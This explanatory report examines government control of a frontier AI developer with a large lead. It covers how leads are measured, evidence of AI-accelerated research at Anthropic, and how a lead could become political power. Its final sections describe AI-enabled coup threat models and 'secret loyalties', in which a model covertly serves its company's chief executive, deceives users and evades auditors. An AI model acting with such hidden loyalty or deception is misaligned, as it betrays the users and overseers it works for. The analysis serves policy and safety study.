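# Government control of advanced AI when one private developer is far ahead, and the risk of misuse by a future national leader

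## The question and the terms it uses

Private companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Suppose one of them trained a model that every rival would need a year to match, and that could do much of the work of software engineers, weapons researchers and intelligence analysts. The government could leave the model with the company, under a chief executive whom no voter chose, or take control of it. If the government took control, the next president would inherit the model along with the staff, contracts and legal orders that keep it running, and the officials making the decision could not know who that president would be.

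The one-year lead is hypothetical. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on one public index of capability and three points apart on another. But public indexes cover only the models that outsiders can test, and a company may have better ones.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A company that only rents their models is not a frontier developer, even if it is much larger. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its best model, released or not. If a company finishes a model in January and keeps it in-house, and its nearest rival finishes an equally good one the following January, the lead was twelve months, even if customers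 saw no difference between the two companies' products that summer.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, and with some skill can train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing certain requests. Because the file can be copied, a government can obtain the weights without taking them from the company, which it could not do with a railway or a steel mill. Both could then run the model, so a takeover meant to curb the company's power may leave that power intact and give the government similar power.

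Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. It matters here because a company a year ahead could use its best model for its own research, security or lobbying while the public knew only of an older product.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that would follow if AI did most of the work of improving AI. A shortage of skilled researchers limits how fast AI improves. A model that could do their work would remove that limit, because its owner could run thousands of copies at once. The copies would produce a better model, which would do the research faster still. It is disputed whether progress would keep accelerating this way, since experiments also need computers and time. If it did, a one-year lead could amount to many years of ordinary progress, and the rival might never catch up.

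Nationalisation is the transfer of a company, or of its key assets, to state ownership. Soft nationalisation is state control over a company that stays in private hands, through contracts, rules, equity stakes, security demands or threats. American commentators in 2026 used "nationalisation" for very different policies, so a politician's position on "nationalising AI" reveals little unless the policy is specified. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the AI companies and give their owners twenty dollars and bus fare as compensation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) also uses the verb "nationalise" in its headline, but the article criticises federal ownership stakes in private firms, which can be small. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written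 for the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes central management and state ownership of AI together.

### Owning a company and controlling its model

An owner has a claim on a company's profits and usually a vote on its directors, but neither gives the owner control of a model. A government with five per cent of the shares and no seat on the board cannot tell the company's engineers what to run. Even a government that bought every share might depend for months on the few hundred employees who already understood the system.

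A government can also control an AI model without owning its developer. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's public models, because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses the episode and treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a wide range of measures. On this view, what matters is who has custody of a model, who grants access to it and who makes the final decisions about it.

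Those matters come down to four powers: to see the model, to give it orders, to release it and to stop it.

Seeing the model means knowing that it exists, testing it and learning what the company does with it. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary thirty-day process for developers to give the federal government access before release. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to what its employees have. People with only this power can raise an alarm but depend on others to act.

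Giving the model orders means choosing which tasks it works on and which it refuses. Whoever holds this power can use the model for their own ends, whether that is a company having a thousand copies write code or a ministry having a thousand copies read citizens' messages. This power was at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, when the company tried to keep mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons off limits.

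Releasing the model means deciding who else may use it: everyone, a list of approved customers, or nobody. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain critical software. Whoever controls a model gives up part of the advantage it confers by releasing it widely, and keeps all of that advantage by never releasing it.

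Stopping the model means ending its use or its training. American legislators have proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for risky AI as a protective measure. Less obviously, an official who can shut down a company's main product can also threaten to do so, and may use that threat to get other demands met. The power to stop the model extends only to copies that its holder can physically reach. Once a ministry runs the weights on its own machines, a switch in the company's data centre cannot stop that copy.

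One body rarely holds all four powers, and a government may acquire them one at a time. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will start with reporting and testing, then set conditions on training and deployment, and later bring classified work into the companies and get priority for government tasks. It would nationalise the companies outright only if these steps failed to satisfy it, or after a crisis. In this sequence, the state would first gain visibility, then a say over release and stopping, and only later the power to give orders. If that forecast is right, the most dangerous power would arrive late, perhaps without any single moment at which the public could object to a takeover.

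A cloud company that hosts a model could also hold some control over it, because the company can see some of what happens on its machines and can switch them off. According to press reports, Amazon Web Services alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5.

### Who raised the question, and what they proposed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI smarter than themselves, published an early and detailed forecast on 4 June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people do.

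He thought the government's relationship with the AI companies might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or take the form of a joint venture among the cloud providers, the AI companies and the state. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helped novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the American companies.

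Aschenbrenner called his main claim a description of what would happen, but he also argued that it should happen. He thought that no private company could protect its weights from the full effort of a foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what Aschenbrenner expected to be the most powerful of all weapons. He trusted the public chain of command, with its courts, its laws and its officers who refuse illegal orders, because it had lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies had failed their first test. He was less sure how the government project should be designed. Congress and even the vice president had known nothing of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. He admitted that hardly anybody had worked on the wider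 question of checks and balances.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection also applies to his forecast of a government project, because he expected officials to act once they saw AGI coming. The dates he gave have not yet passed. The Cairo Review judged in 2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation but that soft nationalisation had begun. Soft nationalisation is closer to the arrangement of contractors and consortia he described than the word "Project" suggests.

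The heads of two leading developers publicly addressed the question in 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered questions on the social platform X over the weekend before 2 March. OpenAI had just signed an agreement with the Pentagon, hours after the department blacklisted Anthropic, according to Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026). Altman wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, as Futurism reported. In the same session, he said he was terrified of a world in which "AI companies act like they have more power than the government". Although he deferred to elected government in principle, he called its treatment of Anthropic an extremely scary precedent, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference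 to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

Later in the year his emphasis had shifted. In a podcast interview covered in NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*, he said AI could go badly wrong if people lost control of it, or if a single person, company or country became far more powerful than everyone else. He preferred several companies with competing systems, and added that it would not be good if only OpenAI had the technology. That view is hard to reconcile with a single government project, unless the government were very firmly restrained.

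In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and he doubted whether its political systems were mature enough to wield it. The next month he told an Indian podcast host that he was somewhat uncomfortable with how power had concentrated in a few companies, "almost by accident", as Fortune (2026) reported. He discussed the issue most fully in September, in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said that he had always found it very strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he agreed with people who asked why the government was not doing it. When the interviewer asked whether he would give it up, he replied that he would do so to the right combination of governments, because a single one "could abuse this technology just as easily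 as a single company could". He added that he was not sure about handing anything over, and spoke of oversight or "joint governance" by a group of democratically elected governments.

Altman and Amodei both run companies whose value depends on how this question is settled, and neither has offered to hand over a model. Their doubts about private control still deserve some weight because they go against their own interests. Their proposals lack detail, though. In these interviews, Altman did not describe how a government project would work, and Amodei did not say which governments would take part in joint governance or which of the four powers they would hold.

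### The two worries

The worry about the company is that it could gain power that citizens cannot vote on and no court could check in time. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranks AI companies as a tier of risk because they control large data centres, train the best models, know most about how to use them, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people whose opinions they could shape. A chief executive with a year's lead might use the model to dominate markets, sway an election or break into government systems. Aschenbrenner thought it quite plausible that such a person could overthrow the US government without help from employees, because AI would by then do most of their work.

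The worry about state control is that a head of government could use the model against the country's own citizens and institutions. A government already controls soldiers, police, prosecutors and tax records. A leader who wants to misuse them today needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some refuse. A model that obeyed every order could watch, sort and plan without those officials. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's central demand in his January essay was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A leader who ignored that demand might win office lawfully, years after the government took control of the model, and find the means of control already in place.

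### Why the United States is the main case

This report focuses mainly on the United States because the leading developers are there and because its government would have to take a visible step to control them. As The Cairo Review explains, the Chinese party-state can already steer private AI companies through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance, so it has less reason to seize one.

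American terms of office also follow a fixed calendar. Democrats retake Congress in 2027, as the Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), and the next presidential term begins in January 2029. Any powers over AI that the present administration acquires and still holds at that point will pass to a president who has not yet been elected.

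## How to measure a developer's lead and what a year of it is worth

A developer's lead is the time a rival needs to catch up, so it can be measured only after the rival has done so. An official who must decide before then whether a company is a year ahead has to estimate the lead from past gaps between companies and from what companies disclose about their unreleased models.

### Counting the days until a rival catches up

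The most useful public record is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, on a scale that puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A company's lead can be measured as the time between its release of a record-setting model and the first release by another company of a model that scored at least as high. The table shows this lead for six models, using scores that Epoch had collected by 1 September 2026.

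| Record model | Score | Release | First match by another company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 126.2 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), 29 February 2024 | 11½ months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 31 March 2025 | 3½ months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | 7 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | 3½ months |
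| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 16 April 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 9 June 2026 | 1½ months |

A lead of almost a year has existed once, when for fifty weeks no other developer had a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 could not do a research engineer's job, and the lead gave OpenAI little beyond a commercial advantage. The danger of a one-year lead depends on what the leading model can do, which the length of the lead does not measure.

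The seven-month lead for o3 shrinks to twelve weeks if Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, counts as a match. Grok 4 was released in July 2025 and scored 146.9, only 0.2 points less than o3. Epoch's margin of error for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so the two models may well have been equal. Epoch has since changed its method to estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Those percentages would be more useful to an official than a ranking, which would put Astra ahead in both cases without showing that the second result is much more certain.

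A composite of many tests is also more reliable than a single test, because a developer can train a model to do well on one test without improving it much at anything else. Even composites differ on close comparisons, as the two public indexes did on the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Commentators often cite a much shorter figure for how long anyone stays in front. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which draws on work by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Companies stay in front for longer, because the count includes cases where a company beat its own record. Only nine of the 17 record-setters in Epoch's data, which run from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, took the record from another company. OpenAI held first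 place for seven months in 2025 and for another six months up to June 2026, each time with a series of models.

The most recent change in the lead was the fastest, and it shows that comparing released models can badly overstate a lead. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Five points are worth about four months of progress at the recent average rate. Yet by 19 November, as Zvi reported, OpenAI had matched the score with GPT-6.2 Astra. No company trains a frontier model in ten days, so OpenAI's model must have been well advanced when Fable 5.2 came out. The real gap was a week or two at most, but a comparison of released models on 10 November would have put Anthropic four months ahead.

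### How far behind everyone else is

Epoch AI calculated that after January 2026, open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. So four months after a company reaches some capability, other people can usually run something comparable on their own machines. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

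Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, a level that OpenAI had passed about four months earlier, in March.

A one-year lead over every rival would be about three times the current gap between closed and open-weight models, and several times the recent gaps between the leading American companies.

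### What a year is worth

Frontier scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. GPT-5 scored 150, so a gain of 15 points would put the frontier at 165 a year after its release. The actual frontier was close to that. Claude Fable 5, the best released model that August, scored 162, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. A company with a one-year lead would therefore have a model somewhere between Fable 5 and Astra while its nearest rival had only GPT-5.

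Task length is another way to measure what a year's lead is worth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each estimated in 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, so if the leader's model could do a task that takes a person a full eight-hour working day, a rival's model one year behind could do one that takes an hour. However, METR considers its measurements unreliable above sixteen hours, and the best models reached that length in the spring of 2026, so task length can no longer distinguish between the leading companies.

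Both conversions use average rates, but progress has been uneven. Epoch's gap between open-weight and closed models was four months in time and 8 points in score, which implies a much faster rate of progress than the average of 14 points a year. The frontier score rose quickly in that period, from 150 in October 2025 to 162 in April 2026. An official who converted the 8 points at the average rate would have estimated a lag of seven months instead of four.

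A one-year lead was also worth less when GPT-4 was the leading model. Epoch's trend for models of that generation, which did not reason step by step before answering, is only 6 points a year.

### If AI speeds up the research

Suppose one company's AI becomes good enough to make its research ten times as fast, while its nearest rival, three months behind, still works at the old pace. In the three months the rival needs to reach the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in thirty months. At the old rate of 15 points a year, that is 37.5 points, most of the roughly 43 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

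This illustration assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once and lasts the full three months. It also assumes that the leader has enough computing power, that nothing leaks to the rival, and that a point on the index continues to mean what it means now.

After three months, the rival reaches the level at which the leader's research sped up. If the same methods work for the rival, its own research also becomes ten times as fast, and the two companies then progress at the same speed. The leader is still three months ahead, but its lead in capability has grown from less than 4 points to 37.5. The rival closes that gap within three months if the leader then reaches a limit and stops improving, but the gap keeps growing if the leader keeps accelerating.

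The length of a lead in months is therefore a poor guide by itself to when a government should worry. A three-month lead at ten times the old pace of progress is worth two and a half times as much as a one-year lead at the old pace. A milder case, in which progress runs at twice the old pace, may be closer to the present. A year's lead would then be worth about 30 points, and a six-month lead would be worth what a year's lead used to be.

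### Evidence that the speed-up has begun

Nobody has reported a tenfold speed-up in any company's progress. The evidence for a smaller speed-up grew during 2026, and most of it concerns Anthropic.

The early evidence on how much AI speeds up a developer's research was weak. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR (2026) judged in May that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more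 likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated one of the company's leading indicators from the private figures as 1.97.

The August wording was therefore accurate but not very informative. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

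The fullest evidence came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reading internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times that rate.

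The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On that version, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

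The number is uncertain, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the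 speed-up risked giving others a roadmap.

Some acceleration at Anthropic is very likely, since even METR's lowest estimate of the speed-up is above one. The best single guess is a doubling, which surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

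Epoch's public index provides a partial check from outside the company. Epoch fitted a trend line to the scores of models released up to June. For the week Fable 5.2 came out, the line predicted a score of about 168, with a 90 per cent range that went up to about 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at about the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that this is just one data point.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose that AI makes 55 per cent of the work of building a model twelve times as fast, and that the remaining 45 per cent, such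 as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50 per cent, of the old time. If AI did its share instantly, the company would still move only 2.2 times as fast. To move ten times as fast, the company would need AI to speed up more than nine tenths of its work.

Sources disagree mainly about whether that will happen soon. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Staff told the evaluators that AI mostly assists researchers and does little on its own, with some signs that this will change. Zvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. OpenAI gives a later date for a related goal,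 saying it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies benefit from appearing close, which is a reason to prefer METR's figures to theirs.

Anthropic's doubling would not by itself give it a lead. METR compared the company with its own past, and if OpenAI and Google have sped up equally, the order of the companies has not changed.

### What shortens a lead, and what hides one

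Theft of the weights would shorten a lead most abruptly, because the thief would have the leader's model the same day. Running many copies of it would take a lot of computers, which some thieves could get more easily than others. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Smuggling narrows the difference a little. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that about three billion dollars' worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

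Departing employees take methods with them, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that those methods are valuable. The company told METR it was removing information that could speed up other developers. If the speed-up came from know-how rather than more computing power, as METR believes, a few people changing jobs could take much of it to other developers. METR's data included records that attributed progress to particular members of staff.

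A rival can also copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This requires access to the model, so a company's lead may well last longer if it doesn't release its best model.

Limits on computing power can slow the leader as well as its rivals. Better methods do not help the leader much if its experiments have to wait for chips, and a rival with more chips may catch up by running more experiments. Supply can shift quickly, as when Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in those chips from one quarter of 2026 to the next. A leader that pauses training for safety reasons also loses ground until it resumes, unless its rivals pause too.

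The simplest way for a company to hide its lead is not to release the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, explains why a company might come to prefer this. A model that can do AI research is most valuable to the company when used for that research, and the company furthest ahead gains the most from it, which extends its lead. Selling access would bring in money but would also show competitors what is possible. The report predicts that companies will use a growing number of advanced systems only internally and will never release some of them. It warns that a company could build up economic and political power this way without anyone outside noticing until democratic institutions were already under strain.

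So far the leading companies have kept releasing record-setting models every few months, with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model the clearest exception. But the models they sell still lag behind the ones they have. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026. Their scores raised the estimate of the company's acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published shortly before.

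Stix and colleagues proposed that companies tell selected government agencies what a system can do before using it internally, perhaps in return for energy supplies and help with security. They also noted that many of these concerns would remain if a company merged with a government project. A state laboratory could hide a lead from voters and legislators, as a company can hide one from the state.

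OpenAI has suggested a measure that might make unreleased models easier to compare. Zvi's *AI #197* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A base model is one that has finished the first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. If every developer tested its base models on the same unpublished text, an inspector could rank them before release. The ranking would not include gains from the later stages of training, which Epoch AI links to the faster progress since 2024.

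### What an official would need to see

To establish that a company is a year ahead, an official would need the following.

1. A dated list of every model that the company and each serious rival have trained or are training, released or not. Figures from the leader alone cannot prove a lead.
2. Scores for all these models on several kinds of test, with margins of error, from one outside body that ran every test under the same conditions. This is feasible: according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
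3. The date on which the leader first had a model as good as the best one any rival has now. If that date is less than twelve months ago, the leader has not yet been a year ahead.
4. The rivals' forecasts for their next models, along with the computing power they have and have ordered. A rival with an equally good model a few weeks from completion ends the lead, whatever the past record.
5. The current pace of research at each company, from records of training efficiency, computing use and the share of work that AI does. These records show whether the gap in capability is widening while the gap in months stays the same.
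6. An account of how the leader uses its best model internally, including who may give it orders and how many copies run at once.
7. Security logs and a record of departures among senior researchers, to judge whether the weights or the main methods have already reached someone else.
8. The unredacted evidence behind all of this, in the hands of people who may compare one company's secrets with another's. METR had such evidence for Anthropic's acceleration, but the public version left most of it out.

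## How a leading company could turn its lead into political power

A company with a better model than its rivals would gain power over a government only if it could either make officials give in to its demands or act without their consent.

### Cotra's argument

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, how a technical lead could become political power. Her argument has four steps.

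1. Defence against AI comes to need AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive cars. AI already finds so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to repair them in time. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that AI commits at great speed, and police may need drones to stop murderers who use drones.
2. If progress is fast enough, only the leader's AI is good enough for defence. If AI greatly speeds up research, the present lead of a few months could become so large a gap in capability that neither human institutions nor rival AI systems could protect anyone from the leader's system. People might then have to rely on Anthropic's Claude to protect them from Claude.
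3. The police and the armed forces come to depend on that one company.
4. The company can exploit its position in two ways. It can make its AI loyal to its own values or to its chief executive's orders, in which case, Cotra writes, the US government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. Or it can keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

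The problem would arise even if AI stayed under human control, because a perfectly obedient model would obey the company.

The first step is most convincing for computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. It is less convincing elsewhere. Officials who count paper ballots by hand do not need AI to protect the count, and a weapon with no network connection is hard for any model to reach. The second step requires research to speed up far more than the rough doubling METR found at Anthropic in October 2026. Cotra sees a good chance of such a gap, but in her view it depends on how quickly AI improves once it can do research as well as people.

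Her argument combines several routes to power, and some of them require much less than others.

### Making the state dependent

A company could gain leverage over a government without breaking any law. Suppose the police, the tax office and the air force all used the company's models. If its chief executive asked ministers to drop an investigation, they would know that the company could disrupt all three by withdrawing its service, even if nobody mentioned it.

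This works only if the government uses AI for tasks it cannot interrupt, one supplier is clearly better than the others, and the government has no fallback. No supplier is clearly better today. Cotra herself calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable, so an American agency that lost access to one could switch to the other.

Foreign governments are more exposed, because the best models all come from one country. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the British government was assessing how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security. It was doing so partly because the American restriction on Fable 5 in June 2026 had applied to foreign users. A government imposed that restriction, but a company could also cut off customers that depend on its models.

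A government could protect itself by keeping its own copy of the weights. The copy would gradually become outdated, and it would contain anything harmful the company had hidden in the model.

### Economic dominance

If a company's AI could do most paid work better than people and for less money, the company could take over one industry after another. It could spend the profits on lobbying and election campaigns, and the government would come to rely on the taxes it paid. To get this far, the company would need enough chips to serve the whole economy and a lead long enough that no rival could offer something nearly as good for less. The government would also have to choose not to break up the company or tax away most of its gains.

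No company is close to this. Kahn puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate in the summer of 2026 at $65 billion, less than one per cent of annual US federal spending. But the rate had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, and the company's ambitions are much larger. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, claimed a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer.

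In August 2026 a dispute broke out over whether Amodei expected Anthropic to dominate in this way. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him Amodei said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point", as Kahn reported. Anthropic's head of communications called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, a senior engineer at the company, also denied it and said that Anthropic worried most about the concentration of economic power, according to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard and believed some version of the story.

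Amodei replied in a long post on X that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", whatever the regulations, because models improve as developers spend more on computing. He wrote that open-weight models help a little but shift power towards whoever has the most chips, which mainly means the leading developers. He thought well-designed rules could restrain those developers, including his own company. Kahn adds that Amodei distinguished this tendency from a future in which only one or a few companies exist.

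Amodei did not say whether he had made the remark, as David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, pointed out on 17 August (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026). But the remark is hearsay, and the man who made it public dropped the claim, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic intends. Amodei's written statement is better evidence about the risk, because it shows that the head of one of the leading developers believes AI concentrates power even if nobody intends it to.

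### Exclusive access to a dangerous capability

A company might also keep its best model to itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize a state using AI in place of human supporters. They expect access to the strongest AI to narrow in two ways.

Fewer organisations will have the most advanced AI, because training costs are rising, the first developer to automate its research may leave the others behind, and a government may merge several projects into one. The leading developer will probably not share its most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, and will have good safety reasons for withholding them.

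Second, fewer people inside the leading organisation will have access to the best models. Many researchers need them for their work today, but if AI takes over that work, the company can withdraw their access. Meanwhile, a chief executive can demand unmonitored use, arguing that it makes him more productive. He and a few colleagues could then have a far better model than anyone outside knew about.

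To turn such access into force, they would still need a capability that can coerce a state. Hacking is the quickest option because it requires no factory. New weapons require materials, machinery and tests, which are harder to hide. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a company would not have to match the whole US military. But Forethought also says that the danger depends on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. Seizing an army's own machines by hacking would work only if the army had already deployed autonomous weapons widely.

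A milder version of exclusive access occurred in April 2026. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it and found that it could also carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to a small group of customers and to the partners in the Project Glasswing programme, including Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

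This was a sensible way to handle a dangerous model, and general release would probably have done more harm. But Anthropic chose the partners by its own criteria, and no law specified which hospitals, banks or foreign governments it should protect first. Organisations outside the programme had to wait and could not appeal. A less scrupulous company could have used the same freedom to reward its friends or to keep the model secret.

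Anthropic's advantage did not last long. Later in 2026, in the Firefox test that Bogaart and colleagues described, an open-weight model worked backwards from repairs. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, but the test shows how soon others can acquire part of such a capability. A company with a year's lead would have longer to use the flaws it had found.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its official users while covertly serving someone else. If a company's chief executive could build loyalty to himself into models that the government then adopted, he would have AI systems secretly working for him throughout the state without having to recruit any officials.

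Forethought considers it very difficult at present to make a model secretly loyal to one person. Developers can train a model to deceive its users, but the deception is crude and easy to discover, and the training takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Automated research would remove many of those colleagues. A chief executive could have AI systems do the work, and once one generation of models was loyal to him, he could order it to make the next generation loyal too. The loyalty might therefore be in place years before any ministry tested a model it wanted to buy.

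The plan to give a model a secret loyalty would succeed only if auditors missed it, which is uncertain because detection methods will also improve. According to the paper, the greatest worry is a company far ahead of everyone else, because auditors would have to examine its models with weaker AI. They might also lack access to the training data or the model's inner workings. A long lead therefore makes a secret loyalty harder to find as well as more useful to its owner.

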